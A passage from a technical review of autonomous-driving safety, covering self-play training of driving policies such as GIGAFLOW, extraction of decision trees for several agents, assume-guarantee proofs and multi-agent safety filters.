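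Retraining spreads such effects more widely. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retrains a nuPlan planner on its own correctable mistakes over several rounds. They note that each update changes which states the planner encounters and may expose new mistakes. They mix earlier corrections into each new round to limit forgetting, but this does not guarantee that old faults stay fixed.

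### Repair with several learning agents

Neither of the November 2026 papers tested repair with several learning agents. Guan and Li edit one car's policy, and Kresse and colleagues repair one controller at a time. If every car used the same policy, a patch would also change how the surrounding cars behave, so a proof based on their old behaviour would no longer apply.

Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey (2023), in *Counterexample-Guided Policy Refinement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply repair to several agents. In their example, two agents move on a grid and one is about to enter a burning square. Moving up immediately would avoid the fire but cause a collision with the other agent, so the correct repair is to wait one step and then move up. The agents also share one network, so correcting one changes all of them. The method therefore penalises every kind of violation during repair,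 not just the one it is trying to fix, and accepts an update only if the estimated benefit is positive.

In one test, Gangopadhyay and colleagues used a platoon of three cars. A targeted search found 96 violations, 50 of them collisions. The first round of repair, which looked for safe ways to reach the goal, left five collisions. A second round, which put safety ahead of reaching the goal, removed these. The researchers checked the repaired policies by searching for failures again, and left formal verification to future work.

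## Training many simulated cars together by self-play

The platoon that Gangopadhyay and colleagues repaired had only three cars, whereas in city traffic dozens of drivers merge, give way and cut in without knowing one another's destinations. Self-play, which AlphaZero used to learn chess and Go, can train a policy for such traffic without anyone writing rules for the other drivers, because copies of the same policy drive the other cars and improve along with it.

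The best-known simulator for training simulated cars by self-play is GIGAFLOW, which Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) built at Apple and described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*.

### One network for every driver

GIGAFLOW runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 road users in each. It places the road users at random on one of eight artificial maps, which it stretches, skews and mirrors to get 128 versions. Each one receives a random destination and up to three waypoints. Nobody scripts the scenes, and training uses no recordings of human driving.

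Every 0.3 seconds, each agent picks one of 12 actions, which combine four changes in forward acceleration with three in sideways acceleration. Together, 150 agents have $12^{150}$, or about $10^{162}$, joint actions. No program could run the backward calculation of recoverable states over so many combinations. Training doesn't require listing them, because each agent chooses only its own action. It bases this choice on the nearby road and traffic lights and on the size, position and velocity of up to 20 other agents within 200 m, but it does not receive their destinations.

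A single neural network with about 3 million parameters controls every agent, from pedestrians to lorries. The network receives extra inputs that describe the agent it is controlling: its size, how strongly it responds to the controls, and the weights in its reward. Reaching a waypoint earns 1 point, and a collision at speed $v$ (in m/s) gives

$$R_{\text{collision}}=-(\alpha+0.1\,v),$$

where GIGAFLOW draws $\alpha$ at random between 0 and 3 for each agent. Other terms discourage leaving the road, running red lights, harsh manoeuvres and straying from the lane, mostly with random weights too. Some agents therefore drive cautiously, while others jump red lights or even drive against the traffic. Since agents do not know their neighbours' weights, the network has to learn to cope with all of these drivers. To make traffic still less predictable, up to 5 per cent of agents occasionally receive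 no data about other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply at random moments.

The network learns with PPO. Most driving is uneventful and contributes little to training, so GIGAFLOW discards steps whose outcomes almost exactly matched a second network's predictions. Liu and Feng proposed a similar idea, learning only from safety-critical moments. The filtering removes about 80 per cent of the data and more than doubles the training speed. A full run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. It costs roughly $8,000, at the reported rate of about $5 per million km.

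### Results on outside benchmarks

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one trained policy on three public benchmarks without further training. The table compares the policy's scores, out of 100, with the best earlier scores they list. For CARLA, they obtained the earlier scores by rerunning the methods themselves.

| Benchmark | Best earlier score | GIGAFLOW policy |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, official test routes | 90 | 93 |
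| CARLA, LAV routes | 92 | 99 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 83 | 92 |
| nuPlan, Val14 scenes | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | at most 94.3 | 99.16 |

The policy had trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps, so only nuPlan and Waymax tested it on unfamiliar roads. Both start from scenes recorded in real cities. Once a scene begins, versions of the intelligent driver model control the other cars, although the paper describes these as tests among human drivers.

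In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues watched all of them and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the rest, another car swerved into the policy's car, or the two cars overlapped from the start. The policy also left the road in 0.43 per cent of scenes.

### Three million kilometres among copies

In a separate test in GIGAFLOW itself, the policy drove an average of 3 million km between incidents, defined as any collision or departure from the road. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States and as many as one per 24,800 km in San Francisco.

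The conditions were much easier than in training. Each world held 50 cars, all driven by the same network and set to the strongest aversion to collisions. The researchers removed the random variation in how cars respond to the controls, restored normal traffic lights, and made every car appear 10 cm larger on each side so that the others would leave more room. The cars averaged only about 20 km/h.

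A policy's crash rate depends on the other drivers on the road. Suppose every copy of a policy swerves right when it meets another car head-on. The copies then never collide with each other. But if one human driver in a thousand swerves left, the same policy crashes in one in a thousand of its head-on encounters with humans. The Waymax scenes are each shorter than 100 m, so together they cover less than 4,500 km. The five avoidable collisions alone therefore amount to at least one every 900 km. This shows how much the crash rate can change with the traffic, though it is not an estimate of the rate on real roads, because benchmark designers choose difficult scenes.

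Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a crash penalty must exceed $1/p$ when taking risks earns more reward. For trips of 3 km, $1/p$ would be about a million here, yet GIGAFLOW has a low incident rate with a largest penalty of about 5. This may be because a driver gains little from taking risks when all the other cars are cautious too. It may gain more among drivers who refuse to give way.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found that copies of a policy can drive safely together while following the wrong rules. They trained similar policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use one on real roads. In 63 test scenes, two copies approached a junction or roundabout on a collision course, one on the main road and the other on a side road where it should give way. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave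 way in 59 per cent of the scenes. Hiding the give-way lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one scene. A human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait, and might not brake in time.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They trained policies by self-play with a simple reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, then tested each policy among copies of itself and among cars that replayed recorded human driving.

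They also tried adding a little human data. They first trained a small network $\tau$ to imitate human drivers, then trained the policy $\pi$ by self-play with an extra term in the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid o)\big)\big].$$

Here $o$ is the agent's observation and $\lambda$ is the weight on the extra term. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two sets of action probabilities differ, and it is large when the policy rarely picks an action that $\tau$ often picks. As in DAgger, the comparison uses situations that the policy itself gets into. The last row of the table shows a policy trained mainly by imitation on the full set of recordings.

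| Training | Collisions among copies | Collisions among recorded drivers | Of these, at fault | Off road among recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play, 30 minutes of human data | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play, 30 hours of human data | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation, 52 days of human data | 6.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

A policy trained by self-play alone collided nearly three times as often among recorded drivers as among copies of itself. This was partly because recorded cars cannot react, but most of the collisions were the policy's fault. Adding half an hour of human data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, but it also made the car leave the road more often, so the combined rate fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1 per cent. GIGAFLOW's varied drivers might also narrow the gap between copies and humans, but this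 experiment did not test that.

### How human the traffic is

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call the driving "naturalistic". They observed cars taking turns to merge, making multi-point turns to avoid an accident, and clearing traffic jams, although nobody had programmed these behaviours. They also scored the driving with the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which measures how closely simulated road users match the statistics of recorded ones.

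GIGAFLOW scored 0.62, while the best system in the comparison, which learned from human data, scored 0.66 and the recorded drivers scored 0.72. Cars that never move score 0.50, so its score was only about halfway between theirs and the recorded drivers'. GIGAFLOW did well on avoiding collisions and staying on the road but poorly on speed, where it scored 0.26 and the recorded drivers scored 0.56. A simple hand-written rule controlled the pedestrians.

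*SPACeR* (2025) identifies self-play policies' divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using them on real roads. It addresses this by rewarding agents for acting like a large model trained on human driving. Applied Intuition, which sells simulation software, is adding these agents to its products as traffic for testing other companies' driving systems.

### Replication and successors

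Researchers outside Apple have found GIGAFLOW's results hard to reproduce. Sisask and colleagues trained two models, which scored between 17 and 30 on the three sets of CARLA routes, compared with GIGAFLOW's 92 to 99. They trained each model on only one graphics processor and used networks about a tenth of the size, which probably explains some of the gap.

The reward explains some of the other failures. In 16 per cent of the red-light violations examined, the car avoided the penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane, because the stop line covered only its own lane. Most of the rest arose because CARLA defines a violation differently from the training simulator, a mismatch like the one Prebet and colleagues found. The policy also had no incentive to let pedestrians cross. It stopped for people waiting at a crossing in 39 per cent of test scenes, and it drove in front of people already crossing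 in 15 per cent of the scenes that had them.

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) had more success. It kept self-play but replaced GIGAFLOW's artificial maps with real ones and added roadworks, crashed vehicles and jaywalkers. Its policy had a realism score of 0.63 and scored 94.19 on nuPlan's Val14 scenes, slightly above GIGAFLOW's 93.8. On InterPlan, a set of rare and difficult situations, it scored 70.87, compared with 63.66 for the best earlier system. Its score for avoiding at-fault collisions was 99.0 out of 100 on the ordinary scenes and 95.5 on a larger set of InterPlan scenes, so even this policy causes more at-fault collisions in unusual traffic.

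### From exact positions to cameras

All these tests took place in simulation. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that no one can claim such policies work in the physical world until researchers have transferred them to real vehicles.

One obstacle is that GIGAFLOW-style agents act on precise scene data that hardly any onboard sensors can supply, as *Pictura* (2026) points out. *Pictura* therefore generates simplified camera views fast enough for self-play. Other projects use a teacher and a student, as in policy extraction, but the student is another neural network that works from camera images. *TerraTransfer* (2026) does this with a self-play teacher. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends DAgger to many cars at once, so that the students practise in traffic made up of copies of themselves.

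*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, also trains a teacher in simulation and a camera-based student to copy its planned paths. Normally the teacher controls only one car in each scene, but Xiaomi uses self-play for the version it deploys on real roads. Xiaomi found little benefit from self-play on the nuPlan benchmark and attributes this to nuPlan's rule-based traffic, which does not reward more natural interaction.

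Real cars also respond to the controls differently from simulated ones. Sisask and colleagues had this problem even when moving from one simulator to another. Their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA until the researchers varied the strength of steering and acceleration by up to 10 per cent during training, without giving the policy this information as input. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) describes a full-size vehicle driven by a policy trained only in CARLA, but notes that such deployments remain limited.

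### What companies prove and what they test

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, trains its driving system partly by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes first training large teacher models to drive, simulate traffic and judge the result. The driving teacher is too big to run in a car, so Waymo distils it into a smaller student. This resembles policy extraction, but Waymo does it for speed. The student keeps the large model's structure, so it is not a simple controller that a tool like Z3 could check.

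A separate onboard layer then checks each path the student proposes. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this layer compares the path with physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop". However, the layer is itself partly AI and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. Krasowski and colleagues base their filters on a stated model of how other cars can move, but Waymo gives no such model and no theorem.

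Waymo bases its claim that its safety is "proven, not just promised" on testing. The company reports that over more than 100 million driverless miles, its cars had less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers. This is much stronger evidence than a simulated crash rate, because it includes real sensors, roads and drivers. But it is an average, and does not guarantee that the car avoids a crash in every state. Waymo (2026) also reports billions of miles in simulation, but maintains that they cannot replace driverless miles on the road.

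Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, uses self-play more explicitly. Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) describes a training system called Artificial Community Intelligence, which places simulated cars, buses and pedestrians on maps of real roads. According to Schwiger's *Mobileye Develops a "Social Intelligence" Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), Shashua, the chief executive, told investors that the system can produce a billion hours of training overnight. At GIGAFLOW's speed, that would take about 270 eight-processor machines running for ten hours, so the figure is plausible, though it measures the amount of practice rather than safety. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving lorries, is also working on self-play to give its system practice in situations too rare to meet on the road.

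Mobileye comes closer than Waymo to claiming a proof. It says "formal safety layers" govern the part of the system that controls the car from moment to moment. This follows the 2016 design Shashua co-wrote, which kept hard constraints outside the learned part. But Mobileye does not say in its post what the layers guarantee or what assumptions about other drivers they rely on, so nobody outside the company can check whether the guarantee would hold when another driver cuts in.

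## Extracting decision trees for several agents at once

Self-play trains networks to drive many cars on the same streets, but nobody has yet proved that these cars never collide with each other. The approach in the 2022 survey would first extract a simpler policy from each network. Three extensions of VIPER do this for several agents. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced IVIPER, which extracts each agent's tree separately, and MAVIPER, which grows the trees together. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) added HYDRAVIPER, which trains the trees separately but on data chosen for the whole team.

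### Mistakes that only matter together

IVIPER runs VIPER once for each agent and treats the other agents as part of the environment. While it collects data for one agent's tree, the neural teachers control the other agents. IVIPER weights each state by how much the agent could lose through its worst action, assuming the others act like their teachers.

This assumption can cause IVIPER to give too little weight to a dangerous state. Suppose two cars drive in the outer lanes of a three-lane road, and the middle lane is free. The teachers keep both cars in their lanes, which has a value of 10 for the team. If one car moves to the middle, the value is 9. If both do so at once, they crash, and the value is −50. IVIPER assumes that the other car stays where it is, so the state gets a weight of only 10 − 9 = 1 for each car. Both trees may then learn to move to the middle, because this mistake counts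 for little in training.

MAVIPER averages the weight over all actions the other agents could take. If the other car stays in its lane, the worst action still scores 1 less than the best. If it moves to the middle, the difference is 9 − (−50) = 59. The average is 30, so this state appears in the training data 30 times as often as a state with weight 1, whereas under IVIPER the two appear equally often. MAVIPER also uses the current trees to control all the agents during data collection, so that each tree trains on situations that the other trees' mistakes create.

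The trees then grow in turn, one level at a time. Before MAVIPER adds a question to one tree, it predicts what the other agents' finished trees will do in each training example. It discards examples in which too many of those trees would choose the wrong action, because one agent's correct action helps little if its teammates fail. In the experiments, it kept an example only if at most one agent's tree would be wrong.

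Milani and colleagues tested both methods on small games with agents moving on a flat area. In one game, two defenders have to cover two targets, and an adversary tries to reach the right one without knowing which it is. Against a neural-network adversary, neural-network defenders covered both targets in 90 per cent of games. Defenders using trees at most four questions deep did so in 76 per cent of games with MAVIPER and 32 per cent with IVIPER. IVIPER's two trees mostly used measurements of the same target, while MAVIPER's tended to divide the targets between them.

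Coordination was the main problem for IVIPER in this game. When only one agent used a tree and the rest kept their networks, both methods generally reached at least 75 per cent of the networks' performance with trees six questions deep, except when the adversary used an IVIPER tree.

### One set of data for the team

MAVIPER is slow because it has to build the trees together. HYDRAVIPER coordinates the agents earlier, when it selects the training data, and then fits each tree separately. For a team $\mathcal T$, it averages the teachers' action values:

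$$\bar Q(o,a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal T}Q_i(o,a).$$

Here $o$ contains the observations of all agents and $a$ their joint action. The weight of a situation is the difference between the value of the teachers' joint action and that of the team's worst joint action:

$$w(o)=\bar V(o)-\min_{a_{\mathcal T}}\bar Q\big(o,a_{\mathcal T},\pi^*_{-\mathcal T}(o)\big).$$

The term $\pi^*_{-\mathcal T}(o)$ means that agents outside the team act like their teachers. In the three-lane example, the weight is 10 − (−50) = 60. Both cars' trees train on the same sample of situations.

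HYDRAVIPER also saves simulator runs for later rounds. Data from early rounds are less useful because early trees drive badly and reach situations that better trees would avoid. The program discards situations whose weight is close to zero and makes only enough new runs to replace them. The weights depend only on the teachers, so a situation with no weight in one round would have none in later rounds. If the program discards 1,000 situations and a run has 125 steps, the next round has eight runs.

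After 100 rounds, there are 100 sets of trees to choose from. Testing all of them equally often would waste runs on bad ones. Chen and colleagues treat the choice as a bandit problem, like repeatedly choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. After a few runs with each set, the program always tests the set $m$ with the highest

$$\hat\mu_m+\sqrt{\frac{c\,\ln B}{n_m}},$$

where $\hat\mu_m$ is the set's average score so far, $n_m$ the number of runs it has had and $B$ the total budget. The second term is large for sets with few runs, so a promising set gets another chance after an unlucky start. The theory guarantees an efficient search in one of the games only if $c$ is about 220. Chen and colleagues used 4, which worked best in practice but has no such guarantee.

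Finding the worst joint action requires checking every joint action, and their number grows exponentially with the number of agents. HYDRAVIPER can therefore divide a large team into groups of agents that are close to each other. Seven sets of traffic lights on a road in Ingolstadt had 1,944 joint actions. Splitting the lights into groups of three and four reduced this to at most 72 per group and cut the running time by 20 per cent, with no loss of performance.

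### Results in games and traffic

Chen and colleagues compared the three methods on two games and two simulated roads. The games were cooperative navigation, in which three agents must spread out over three targets without colliding, and physical deception, the game with two defenders. In the traffic tasks, each agent controls the lights at one junction. All trees were at most four questions deep. They repeated each experiment ten times. The table shows average results, with the time taken to extract the trees in brackets. Higher results are better for physical deception, and lower results are better for the other tasks.

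| Task | Agents with trees | Neural teachers | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation, penalty | 3 | 122.7 | 160.9 (41 min) | 144.4 (353 min) | 144.5 (3 min) |
| Physical deception, reward | 2 | 8.2 | 6.9 (34 min) | 7.7 (196 min) | 7.7 (20 min) |
| Cologne, queue length | 3 | 18.9 | 22.1 (564 min) | 25.9 (625 min) | 16.7 (228 min) |
| Ingolstadt, queue length | 7 | 23.0 | 21.5 (1,262 min) | 24.3 (872 min) | 19.8 (187 min) |

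HYDRAVIPER matched MAVIPER in the games and beat it in traffic, in much less time. Compared with the neural teachers, its trees had an 18 per cent higher penalty in cooperative navigation and a 6 per cent lower reward in physical deception. In Ingolstadt, the trees produced queues 14 per cent shorter than the teachers did. Selecting the best of 100 sets of trees may explain part of this advantage, as it may for SafeVIPER. In Cologne, the trees' advantage was within the margin of error.

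Trees fitted only to recordings of the teachers failed badly in traffic, with queues of 138 in Cologne and 169 in Ingolstadt. This supports also letting the students act during training, as DAgger does, when there are several agents.

Both papers measure performance but do not prove any safety property. In cooperative navigation, collisions between agents only add to the penalty. The traffic agents only switch lights, while the traffic simulator SUMO drives the cars. Chen and colleagues say that seven agents is, to their knowledge, the largest coordinated team in this kind of research so far, although some traffic-light studies with neural networks involve hundreds of junctions.

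### Why one car's proof depends on the others

Bastani and colleagues could prove their toy Pong tree safe because the ball always follows the same rules. When several agents share a road, each agent's policy is part of the rules for everyone else. If $a_i$ is the action of agent $i$ and $a_{-i}$ the actions of all the others, the next state from agent $i$'s point of view has the probability

$$P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i})\prod_{j\ne i}\pi_j(a_j\mid s).$$

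The policies $\pi_j$ of the other agents appear in this formula, so changing any of them can change the environment in which agent $i$'s proof has to hold.

For example, the 25 m braking rule used to explain SafeVIPER's proof is safe only while the car ahead keeps its speed. Suppose that car also has a tree, and its designers replace the tree with one that brakes fully for queues. The new tree may well make the front car safer, but it invalidates the proof for the follower's unchanged tree, and the follower may now hit the front car.

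Checking each agent separately can also miss dangers that no single agent creates. In the three-lane example, each car can safely move to the middle lane if the other stays in its own. Both moves pass a check that assumes this, but the cars crash if they move together. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026), it is an open question when checking each agent individually is enough to guarantee that the team is safe.

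A proof about the whole team at once would avoid both problems, but it would have to cover many more cases. Five trees with 31 leaves each have $31^5$, or about 28.6 million, combinations of leaves in a single time step, and about $8\times10^{14}$ over two steps. The formula stays short. With the encoding used for SafeVIPER, each tree needs 61 variables per step, so five trees need 305. The difficulty is searching for a combination that leads to a crash. A solver such as Z3 can rule out many combinations together, but it may still take far too long in the worst case.

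Neural networks make the search even harder. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) presents a method for proving that several neural agents with memory always stay in a safe region. It explains that such proofs must account for several networks, many time steps and the links between successive decisions.

### Symmetry and grouping

If all five cars use the same tree and are interchangeable in the model, it doesn't matter which car is in which leaf, so the 28.6 million combinations shrink to 324,632. But the number still grows quickly with each added car, and real cars are rarely interchangeable. For example, a car about to turn left has different options from the one behind it. Any change to a shared tree also affects every car, so the whole proof has to be repeated.

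Grouping the agents reduces the number of leaf combinations more. Seven trees with 16 leaves each, the most that HYDRAVIPER's trees could have in Ingolstadt, have about 268 million combinations, while a group of three and a group of four have fewer than 70,000 in total. HYDRAVIPER can divide a team if distant agents have little influence on each other, because a small error in the weights does little harm. That is not enough for a proof, because cars leaving one group of junctions drive into the next. A proof about one group must either cover all the traffic the neighbouring group could send or rely on a guarantee about that traffic.

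### Proofs that rely on promises

Assume-guarantee reasoning makes such promises explicit. It divides a proof about a system into proofs about its parts, each of which may assume certain things about the rest. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) describes the simplest version, which one can write as

$$\frac{M_1\models A\rightarrow P\qquad M_2\models A}{M_1\parallel M_2\models P}.$$

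If part $M_1$ has the property $P$ whenever the assumption $A$ holds, and part $M_2$ ensures that $A$ holds, then the two together have $P$.

Let $M_1$ be a follower at 30 m/s that takes one second to react, $M_2$ a leader at 20 m/s, and $P$ the absence of a collision between them. If both can brake at 5 m/s², the follower needs a gap of 80 m, as in the first section. If the leader is guaranteed never to brake harder than 3 m/s², it takes about 67 m to stop instead of 40 m, and the follower needs a gap of about 53 m. The leader's designers can replace its tree without invalidating the follower's proof, as long as the new tree respects this limit.

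However, the promise means that the leader needs 27 m more to stop for an obstacle, exactly the distance that the follower saves. If an obstacle appears 50 m ahead, the leader has to break its promise or hit the obstacle. According to the 2018 paper, the main difficulty of the method is finding promises that are strong enough to be useful and weak enough to keep.

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) applies this reasoning to a line of ten cars, all of them learning agents except the front one. Each agent has to keep its distance from the car ahead between 0 and 200 m. A car in the middle cannot guarantee this alone, because the car behind might hit it and leave it unable to move, so its proof assumes that this never happens. The proofs start with the last car, which has no car behind it and needs no such assumption.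 Each proof then justifies the assumption used for the next car ahead.

All nine agents have the same task, so one calculation, which took 6.5 seconds, is enough for all of them. A joint calculation for only two agents and a front car was less than 3 per cent complete after 12 hours. When Brorholt and colleagues reduced the maximum distance to 50 m, the joint calculation took 78 minutes and the separate one took 3 seconds. They computed safety filters, but the traditional form of the rule is for components whose behaviour is already fixed, such as extracted trees.

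This method suits a line of cars because the promises can follow the order of the cars. At a crossroads where everyone gives way to the right, four cars can each be waiting for the next, so the promises form a circle and may guarantee nothing. For example, if two drivers each promise to stay out of a junction provided that the other stays out, both can drive in without breaking their promises, because neither promise's condition is met.

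One way to avoid this is to make each promise depend only on the past. Each driver promises to stay out at the next step if the other has stayed out so far. Then neither driver can enter first, and they cannot both enter at once. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses related circular promises, in which every agent relies on the others' obligations while fulfilling its own. In the two-driver example, nobody ever crosses the junction, so useful promises must also specify who goes first.

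*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) gives each agent a contract that states what it may assume and how likely it must be to complete its part of the task. A new policy that meets the same contract can replace the old one without any change to the other agents. In the paper's example, three chess pieces open gates for each other in a maze. The pieces can share a square and an idle piece never blocks the others, whereas cars cannot share space and even a parked car can block a lane.

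All these methods need guarantees about how each agent will behave. A designer can check whether an extracted tree satisfies such a guarantee, but human drivers have no tree to check, so a proof has to assume something about their behavior, such as that they obey traffic law.

### Newer attempts

As of December 2026, no published work appears to both extract policies for several learning vehicles and prove that the vehicles never collide. Two papers from 2026 come close in different ways.

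*CoopDistill* (Fang, Zhao et al., 2026) trains a shared policy for groups of 6 to 12 simulated vehicles, some of which behave like human drivers. A conventional planner first calculates how hard each connected vehicle should accelerate or brake along its fixed path. The learned policy can then adjust the speeds and paths, for example to steer around a blocked vehicle. The program simulates both plans a short way ahead and uses the learned one only if the simulation shows no collision involving a connected vehicle and at least as much progress as the planner's version.

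The connected vehicles had no collisions in 480 test runs at each of three sites: a merging area, a roundabout and a junction. All vehicles got through safely and in time in 100, 98.8 and 89.0 per cent of runs respectively. By the $3/N$ rule, the collision rate at each site could be as high as 0.6 per cent. The conventional planner also had no collisions, so the main benefit of learning was that more vehicles got through, with 7 to 27 per cent less delay. The policy is a neural network, despite the word "distillation" in the paper's subtitle, and Fang and colleagues rely on predictions and tests for its safety.

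*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, by Farooq and Iqbal, does extract trees and check them, but for drones. Three to seven drones move on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, exchange messages and try to reach three targets within 200 steps. A collision means that two drones enter the same square. Farooq and Iqbal translate the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events. To avoid a joint model of all the drones, they check one pair at a time and add up the results:

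$$P(\text{any collision})\;\le\;\sum_{i<j}P(i\text{ and }j\text{ collide}).$$

Five drones form 10 pairs and seven form 21. The complete check took 52 minutes for five drones and nearly four hours for seven. The calculated collision probability was 0.3 per cent for five drones and 0.41 per cent for seven, both below the chosen limit of 1 per cent. For three drones, a joint calculation was still possible and gave 0.10 per cent, close to the 0.12 per cent obtained by adding the probabilities for each pair.

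The sum is an upper bound only if the probability for each pair is correct. But two drones' behaviour also depends on the others nearby, which Farooq and Iqbal estimate from 1,000 simulated runs. They do not claim that their results are guaranteed upper bounds. By their own figures, each pair's probability could be wrong by 0.08 percentage points, or 1.68 points over 21 pairs. Adding this to 0.41 per cent gives 2.09 per cent, more than twice the limit, although they write that the total would remain well below it. The estimates also describe the drones' current policies, so replacing one drone's tree would require new data for its neighbours.

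A further gap arises if the original networks fly the drones, because the trees chose a different action in 2.1 per cent of cases. In the worst case, every disagreement could lead to a collision. Over 200 steps, this puts the upper bound on the collision probability at 420 per cent, which gives no guarantee because it is above 100 per cent. Farooq and Iqbal therefore tested the networks in simulation, where about 0.2 per cent of runs had a collision. Letting the trees fly the drones would remove this gap, but not the uncertainty about the neighbours.

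They suggest replacing the estimates with ranges that contain the true values with 99 per cent confidence. They expect this to raise the calculated probability for five drones from 0.3 to about 0.8 per cent, still within the limit. Even this stronger result would be a chance constraint that allows up to one collision in a hundred missions, whereas the 2022 survey required cars to satisfy their safety constraints at all times.

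## Safety filters for several vehicles at once

A safety filter's guarantee holds no matter which policy proposes the actions, so designers can replace one vehicle's policy without the new data that Farooq and Iqbal's method would need. But with several vehicles, the filters must also determine which vehicle gives way.

### Checking joint actions

ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, tested two such filters for agents that move on a grid. The first, a central filter, observes all the agents and the joint action they have chosen. If that action is unsafe, the filter replaces it with a safe one that changes as few agents' choices as possible. For example, if two agents are on neighbouring squares and one chooses to stay put while the other chooses to move towards it, the filter makes the second agent stay put too and deducts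 a penalty from its reward.

Before training, a program has to work out which joint actions are safe in each situation. Each agent can stay or move in four directions, so two agents have 25 joint actions, four have 625 and ten have 9,765,625. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central filter for more than two agents on their four maps.

With two agents, the filter prevented all collisions. Without it, even agents trained with the better of two learning algorithms had some collisions on every map. Raising the collision penalty did not solve this, and on two maps it caused agents trained with the weaker algorithm to stop pursuing their targets.

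The second filter is factored, meaning it divides the map into blocks and gives each block a smaller filter for the agents inside. An agent can cross into the next block only if both blocks' filters allow it; otherwise it stays where it is. The factored filter worked with four agents. In two navigation games of 20,000 training runs each, unfiltered agents collided about 207 times in one and 14,419 times in the other, while filtered agents never collided.

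A moving car cannot stop instantly at the edge of a block, whereas an agent on a grid can always stay where it is. Dividing the map also helps little at a junction, where all the cars that could collide are in the same place. Brorholt and colleagues similarly object that factored filters save much computation only if very few agents ever interact. *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding (Student Abstract)* instead proposes filters that merge and split as the situation changes. According to Brorholt and colleagues, these filters check only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they cannot guarantee safety beyond that.

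### Filters without a central controller

A central filter also requires every car to report its intended action and wait for an answer. In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) showed how to split a central filter into one filter per agent, with no messages between them. For this to work, every combination of actions that the separate filters permit must be safe. Each filter must also be able to track the situation from its own observations, without knowing which actions the other agents chose.

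For each situation, their program starts with one safe joint action and tries adding other actions one at a time. It keeps a new action only if it is safe in combination with everything the other agents are already allowed to do. Suppose two cars approach a narrow gap from opposite ends, and the program starts with both waiting. It can add "go" for the first car, because the second car is only allowed to wait. It then rejects "go" for the second car, because both might go at once, so the first car has the right of way.

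In tests with two agents and 25 joint actions, the central filter permitted 23.30 joint actions on average and the separate filters 22.07. These averages count all situations equally, including those where the agents are too far apart to collide. When the agents are close, the separate filters let at most one of them move into a contested area. Agents with separate filters had no collisions and performed about as well as agents with a central filter.

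Computing the central filter is still a necessary first step, and it is feasible only for small groups. The model behind the filter is also hard to write, and Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions with "subtle but serious bugs" before they had a correct one. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis propose learning the filter when no model or safety specification is available.

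In the line of ten cars that Brorholt and colleagues studied, each car's filter relies on a guarantee that the car behind will not hit it, so the cars need no central filter and exchange no messages. Each car observes only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them. The guarantee also simplifies training. Because no car can be hit from behind, each depends only on the cars in front of it, and the researchers could train the cars one after another, starting at the front.

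The filtered cars had no safety violations in the tests. Their cost, which adds up the distances between cars over 100 seconds, fell to 26,435, compared with 71,871 for filtered cars that acted at random. The best result without a filter was lower, at 16,854, because those cars followed very closely, at the risk of a crash. Most other unfiltered runs had far higher costs, often above 100,000, mainly because of penalties for violations.

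### Four cars that never move

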